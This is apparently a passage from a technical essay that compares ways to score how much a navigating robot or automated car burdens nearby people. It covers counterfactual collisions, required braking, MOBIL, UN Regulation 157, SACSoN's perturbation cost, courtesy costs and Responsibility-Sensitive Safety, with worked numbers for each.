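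A counterfactual collision cost lets a robot rely on people yielding, as long as it has a way out if they don't. This holds only if the robot's policy keeps running in the counterfactual, not if the program replays the robot's recorded path. With the policy running, the robot is penalised only when it couldn't avoid a collision if people failed to yield, so this should cause less excess caution than training among people who never yield. In most encounters the pedestrian still slows down for the robot, and the robot isn't penalised for that.

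Designers can also lower the weight of the cost. In Yao and colleagues' tests, this gave quick gains at first and then mostly added collisions. Nishimura and Yonetani varied the penalty for beeping at people. A lower penalty raised the robot's success rate with 15 people, because it could clear a shorter path, but reduced it with 20, probably because the people it beeped at had no room to move. A weight that suits one density can therefore be wrong for another, and lowering it may hurt in the densest crowds, where a robot most needs help. *Frozone* (2020) makes the robot take full responsibility for avoiding collisions in sparse crowds, where it usually has the space to do so.

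A robot can also use the room that people make for one another. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) follows a pedestrian going its way and switches to someone else if that person slows down. It drove 150 m along a crowded campus corridor, past more than 40 people, and got through a narrow gate without a deadlock. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that moves with the flow of the crowd. In simulation, it froze less often than the comparison planners, both among pedestrians who reacted to it and among replayed ones who could not.

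Following a pedestrian suits the no-reaction assumption unusually well. When we remove a person's reaction to the robot, she still avoids everybody else, including the pedestrian in front of it. The approach only works if somebody is going the robot's way and the robot stays close enough behind to get through before the gap closes.

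## Can a score charge for the effort others make instead?

A counterfactual collision count is the same whether a driver eases off the accelerator or stamps on the brake. Other measures account for people's reactions and penalise the agent for them. Some use the effort a person needed to make and others use the effort the person actually made, which can be very different.

### How hard the driver behind has to brake

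Required deceleration is the gentlest steady braking with which a following driver can avoid a collision. Suppose he closes a gap d at speed v and takes τ seconds to respond, while the agent in front holds its speed. He uses up vτ of the gap before he brakes, so he needs

a = v² / (2(d − vτ))

In the merge from earlier sections, an automated car at 10 m/s moves in front of a driver going 15 m/s, who responds after one second. The result depends strongly on the gap:

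| Gap at the merge | Contact if he never brakes | Required deceleration | Counterfactual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | after 4.0 s | 0.8 m/s² | 1 |
| 10 m | after 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 1 |
| 7 m | after 1.4 s | 6.3 m/s² | 1 |

All three merges count as 1, but in the first the driver only has to slow gently, while in the last he needs most of the 8 or 9 m/s² of braking possible on a dry road. If the gap were below about 6.5 m, he would hit the automated car even at full braking.

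The driver in the 10 m merge braked at 5 m/s², twice as hard as he needed to. Required deceleration ignores the excess, so a nervous driver does not worsen the agent's score by braking too hard. For the score to be unaffected by slow reactions too, the evaluator must fix the response time in advance. If she instead recalculates required deceleration throughout the recording and keeps the highest value, a driver who waits 1.5 seconds instead of 1 before braking raises it from 2.5 to 5.0 m/s², even though the agent behaved the same way.

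Braking before the merge is harder to account for. Suppose the driver sees the automated car's indicator and slows to 12 m/s before the car moves across, 10 m ahead of him. The formula then gives only 0.25 m/s², because he did most of his braking before the calculation started. The evaluator has to find when he began to react and use his speed from just before then, as with a reference path.

### Rules for the merging car

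Traffic simulations have used a limit on the follower's braking for years. MOBIL, a model of how drivers decide to change lanes, allows a change only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set value, typically 4 m/s². As *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* explains, a second rule weighs the driver's own advantage against the disadvantages to others by means of a "politeness factor". The driver changes lanes if

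own gain in acceleration > p × acceleration lost by the followers + threshold

where p is the politeness factor, usually between 0 and 0.5, and the threshold stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial gain. Suppose a change would gain the automated car 1.0 m/s² and cost the new follower 2.5 m/s², with a threshold of 0.2 m/s². If p is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.7 and the car merges. If p is 0.5, it is 1.45 and the car stays where it is.

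MOBIL therefore bans merges that would force others to brake severely, however much the agent would gain, and adds a penalty to discourage the agent from making people brake for a small benefit. With the ban alone, an agent rewarded for speed would have no reason to make others brake less than the ban allows. Neither rule covers a driver who fails to brake, because MOBIL predicts the follower's braking with a car-following model in which every driver responds.

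UN Regulation 157 sets a similar legal limit. It covers automated driving systems on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at up to 130 km/h. Under the version that UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, brought into force in January 2023, an automated car should aim not to make an approaching driver slow down. Where traffic makes that necessary, it must not force the driver to brake at more than 3.0 m/s². The driver's braking must also leave a gap at least as long as the distance the automated car travels in one second.

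The regulation starts his braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins if the automated car has already been moving sideways for a second with the other vehicle in full view of its sensors. Otherwise it starts 1.4 seconds after. In the notation above, with u for the automated car's speed and B for the delay, the smallest permitted gap is

d = vB + u × 1 s + v² / (2 × 3.0 m/s²)

At the speeds in our merge, this comes to 16.2 m with the short delay and 21.2 m with the long one. The 20 m merge is legal only if the automated car has given that second of warning. The 10 m merge is illegal either way, because even though the driver could avoid a collision by braking at 2.5 m/s², he would end up too close.

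The regulation also applies the calculation when another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car. If that vehicle holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever it can do so by braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it must therefore avoid a collision at any gap longer than about 3.8 m. When it moves in front of other drivers, it must leave them more than four times as much room. The extra room allows for what a human can comfortably do, and a counterfactual collision count includes no such allowance.

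If the sensors detect no vehicle behind it, the automated car has to assume that one is just out of range and travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, an automated car doing 100 km/h would need to detect vehicles up to about 81 m behind it to change lanes.

These limits relax in an emergency, so a car that is stopping because its driver has not taken over may make others brake at 3.7 m/s². Later amendments have dealt mainly with other matters. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an adopted supplement restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. The summary lists no change to the 3.0 m/s² limit. UNECE has scheduled a vote in March 2027 on a further supplement, which, among other changes, would clarify the rules for cars that cross from one territory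 into another.

### Predicting a pedestrian's path twice

Pedestrians rarely brake in a way that a formula captures so easily. They veer, hesitate and change pace. A perturbation cost deals with this by comparing whole paths. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, trained a camera-guided indoor robot with such a cost. Their program predicts a pedestrian's path once given the robot's planned movements and once with the robot standing still, and averages the squared difference over the next N = 8 time steps:

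cost = (1/N) × sum of |path given the plan − path if the robot stands still|²

In the crossing encounter, the pedestrian slows from 1.4 to 0.9 m/s because the robot drives on. If the program predicts this in 0.25-second time steps, the two paths are 0.125 m apart after one step and 1.0 m apart after eight, and the perturbation cost is about 0.40. If she slows to 0.7 m/s, it rises to 0.78. The intrusion cost fell to zero when she slowed that much, so the perturbation cost fixes one of the intrusion cost's worst faults. The perturbation cost is zero, as it should be, when the robot halves its speed and lets her walk on.

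But the pedestrian only needed to slow to about 1.04 m/s. The perturbation cost includes her extra caution, while required deceleration does not. This may matter little in training, because the robot learns from predictions of how people usually respond rather than from one nervous pedestrian.

#### Learning how people respond

The cost is only as accurate as the predictor, and recordings in which people stay away from a robot contain few reactions to learn from. Hirose and colleagues therefore sent robots through five office environments for 75 hours and recorded more than 4,000 interactions. For half of the data, they used a policy designed to drive the robots towards people. A predictor trained on this half had a mean squared error of 0.0083, compared with 0.0095 for one trained on the more ordinary half. Both predictors were also trained on simulated crowds.

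The final robot learned from the recordings by adjusting its planned movements to lower the predicted cost. For safety, Hirose and colleagues included a second new cost, which penalised plans that brought the robot's centre within 0.70 m of the predicted position of a person's centre.

They then ran each of three policies 15 times on a real robot, over distances of 13 to 38 m. They asked people to walk around the robot so that every policy met similar situations. The robot carried on after a collision, so a single run could include several collisions.

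| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither new cost | 80% | 20 | 6 | 85.2 s |
| Both costs, ordinary data | 67% | 8 | 11 | 84.9 s |
| Both costs, data from seeking people out | 100% | 1 | 2 | 57.6 s |

The fall from 20 collisions with people to one is too large to dismiss as luck, even with so few runs. However, the first and third policies differ in both new costs, and nobody tested either cost alone. The personal-space cost could have prevented many of the collisions by itself. The middle row suggests that the costs can do harm when the predictor is worse, since that robot failed to reach its goal more often and hit more objects than the one with neither cost.

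Hirose and colleagues report collisions, success and personal space, but they too leave out how far people strayed from their intended paths, which the new cost was meant to reduce. They did ask 17 people to walk around the robot without knowing which policy was running, and these people gave the full method the best ratings on all four questions.

#### Standing still is not the same as being absent

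In the definition of a counterfactual collision, the other person moves as if the agent weren't there, whereas in *SACSoN* she moves as if the agent had stopped. A robot stopped in the middle of a corridor still makes her walk round it, and *SACSoN*'s cost leaves out that effort.

Suppose she is walking at 1.4 m/s and a robot is 6 m directly ahead of her. If it stands still, she has to move sideways at about 0.12 m/s to clear it by the contact distance of 0.5 m. If it drives at her at 1.0 m/s, she has to move sideways at about 0.20 m/s. They then pass after 2.5 seconds, when she is 0.50 m off her original line but only about 0.21 m from where she would have been if the robot had stood still. The average squared difference between those two paths is about 0.015, compared with 0.084 if the baseline were her path with no robot present. A robot that drives straight at people therefore gets a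 smaller penalty because they would have had to avoid it even if it stood still. Hirose and colleagues mention an absent robot as another possible comparison but chose the stationary one for simplicity.

### A robot force that designers can switch off

Removing the robot is easy in a simulation where people move according to explicit forces. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, built such a simulation, in which goals attract people while other people and the robot repel them. They fitted the robot's force to recordings of real people near a robot, which reduced the average error in predicted positions to 0.59 m, from 0.75 m when the robot was treated as another pedestrian.

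During training, their program calculates each pedestrian's next step with and without the robot's force and penalises the robot for the distance between the two positions. This takes far less computation than branching, because it adds only one calculation per pedestrian and doesn't copy the whole simulation. But the penalty measures only the robot's push at that moment, so it doesn't show whether a collision lies ahead.

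For evaluation, Agrawal and colleagues run each scenario twice, once with the force and once without. They compare each pedestrian's two paths by the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could join two people, one on each path, if both could choose their pace as they walked. They tested a robot trained with the penalty and one trained without it in 100 runs of each of five scenarios.

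| Scenario | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving along a pavement with people walking in parallel | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Crossing two streams of people | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Cutting across parallel streams | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Starting inside a circle of people closing in | 4.72 | 4.43 |
| Moving through a crowd that stays in place | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The penalty reduced the disturbance by 5% to 12% in four scenarios and increased it in the closing circle, where the robot could hardly avoid disturbing somebody. The reductions are modest for a robot trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures. The differences are also much smaller than the 0.59 m error in the model's predictions, so they may not carry over to real people.

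Agrawal and colleagues point out that people can change course because they want a closer look at the robot. The measure then counts this as a disturbance, even though they didn't mind it. Someone indifferent to the robot may not change course at all, and so adds nothing to the score.

### Courtesy, and what to compare it with

How far people move is a crude guide to how much they mind. A driver who brakes hard for half a second may end up only a metre or two behind where he would have been. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, therefore compare costs instead of positions. They give the human driver a cost function that covers safety, speed, comfort and progress towards his goal, and penalise the automated car for the increase it causes:

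courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost now − driver's lowest cost in the alternative)

The automated car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues also decided against penalising the car for the driver's entire cost, because that would penalise it for trouble it had not caused and might make it too conservative.

The charge for the driver's effort depends on what the automated car is assumed to do otherwise. It could be absent, do whatever suits the driver best, or carry on as before. In a simulated lane change, all three alternatives gave the same result. As the weight on courtesy rose, the automated car left a larger gap and the driver braked less. When the driver approached faster, the automated car merged behind him.

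The choice of alternative changed the result when the driver wanted to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from his left. The automated car slowed and let him go when the alternative was an absent or helpful car, but it went first when the alternative was a car that carried on as before. He would have had to slow down in that alternative too, so driving on did not increase his cost. Under the same alternative, a robot in the crossing encounter that always holds its speed would have a courtesy cost of zero, however many pedestrians slowed for it, while its counterfactual collision count kept rising.

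The helpful alternative can also lead a car to help one driver at another's expense. In one simulation, an automated car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and its courtesy cost covered an oncoming driver but not the driver behind it. When courtesy had a high enough weight, the automated car backed up to block the car behind until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues present this as collaboration that may not be practical on real roads, but the blocked driver might not consider it collaboration.

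Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive this way. They fitted cost functions with and without a courtesy term to 100 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, then used them to plan paths for 53 others. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones, which supports the idea that drivers weigh the trouble they cause. But Sun and colleagues doubt that designers should simply copy the weight people give to courtesy, since we may want automated cars to be more considerate than people are.

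A driver may also respond to a merge in several ways. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) compares the probabilities of the other driver's actions with and without the automated car, and sets the courtesy reward to e^(−D), where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the automated car doesn't change the probabilities, the reward is 1. Suppose the other driver would have a 90% chance of holding his speed and a 10% chance of braking without the automated car, and the merge changes these to 30% and 70%. D is then about 0.79 and the reward about 0.45. With only these two options, the reward is the same whether the driver brakes lightly or makes an emergency stop.

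### Assuming that others react within limits

Engineers can also leave people's efforts out of the score as long as those efforts stay within stated limits. The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed such a system in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of its rules sets the distance between two cars in the same lane. It assumes that the car behind may accelerate during its response time ρ and then brakes at no less than a minimum rate, while the car in front brakes at no more than a maximum rate:

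d = v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v₁² / (2b_max)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car in front, v₂ is the speed of the car behind, a is the acceleration during the response time, and b_min and b_max are the two braking rates. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

With ρ = 1 s, a = 1 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required distance in our merge is about 41 m, so all three gaps in the first table are too short. Most of that distance allows for an emergency stop by the car in front. If the automated car were certain to hold its speed, the same slow-reacting driver would need only 10 m.

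Unlike a counterfactual collision count, this system is meant to determine who is responsible. A driver must normally keep his distance from the car ahead, but he is not to blame if somebody cuts in and leaves him too little room. The approach aims to guarantee that an agent following the rules never causes a collision, provided everyone else stays within the assumed limits, but others could still hit the agent.

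The result depends almost entirely on the limits someone chooses. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how fast they may accelerate or how long they may take to respond, but it doesn't set their values. If a developer assumes that drivers respond within 0.5 seconds, many merges that would be violations with a limit of 1.5 seconds become acceptable.

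### An easy sidestep and a last-moment jump

Two pedestrians show how these measures compare. Each walks at 1.4 m/s straight towards a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s. The first sees it round a corner 7.2 m ahead, and the second sees it leave a doorway 2.4 m ahead. Both take half a second to respond, so the robot is 6.0 m from the first and 1.2 m from the second when they start to sidestep. Both keep their forward speed and move sideways just fast enough to avoid contact. A third pedestrian, in the same position as the first, is reading a message and never looks up.

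We compute the perturbation cost by comparing each path with the one she would have taken without the robot, up to the moment they pass. The bounded assumption is that people respond within 0.75 seconds and can then step aside at up to 0.5 m/s.

| Measure | Easy sidestep | Last-moment jump | Never looks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual collisions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual collisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
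| Required sideways speed | 0.20 m/s | 1.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Perturbation (average squared gap) | 0.08 m² | 0.10 m² | 0 |
| Bounded assumption | within limits | outside limits | within limits |

Required effort separates the first two pedestrians best. The perturbation cost hardly distinguishes them, because both end up about half a metre to the side. If the program adds up the squared gap over time instead of averaging it, the perturbation cost is four times as high for the easy sidestep as for the jump, because the sidestep lasts longer. A cost that includes acceleration, such as a courtesy cost with a comfort term, would distinguish them better. The crowd simulator's step-by-step penalty should too, because a sudden push moves the next step further.

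The bounded assumption gives the answer most people would want for these two cases, but only because of the limits we chose. If we had assumed that people respond within 0.5 seconds and step aside at up to 1.2 m/s, the jump would also have been acceptable.

The third pedestrian shows why none of these measures can simply replace the counterfactual collision. The perturbation cost is zero because she did not change her path. A predictor that recognised her as distracted would forecast the same path whatever the robot did, so the cost would not penalise even a plan that ran into her. *SACSoN* needs its personal-space cost for such cases. A robot could also lower its perturbation score by working where many people look at their phones.

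Required effort doesn't have this fault, because it depends on what she needed to do. But it is the same in her encounter as in the easy sidestep. If we deduct 1 point for each metre per second of required sideways speed, the robot loses 0.2 points in each of these two encounters. In the earlier reward example, the right penalty was 1 point if one person in 30 didn't yield, so the effort penalty is only a fifth of what is needed.

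Designers could penalize both, with 1 point for each counterfactual collision and more for the effort. The penalty would then be 1.2 points for the easy sidestep and 2.1 for the jump. Even that is too little for the robot in the doorway. At that distance, a pedestrian who took 0.75 seconds to respond would have to move sideways at about 3.6 m/s, so the robot could hit even people who were paying attention.
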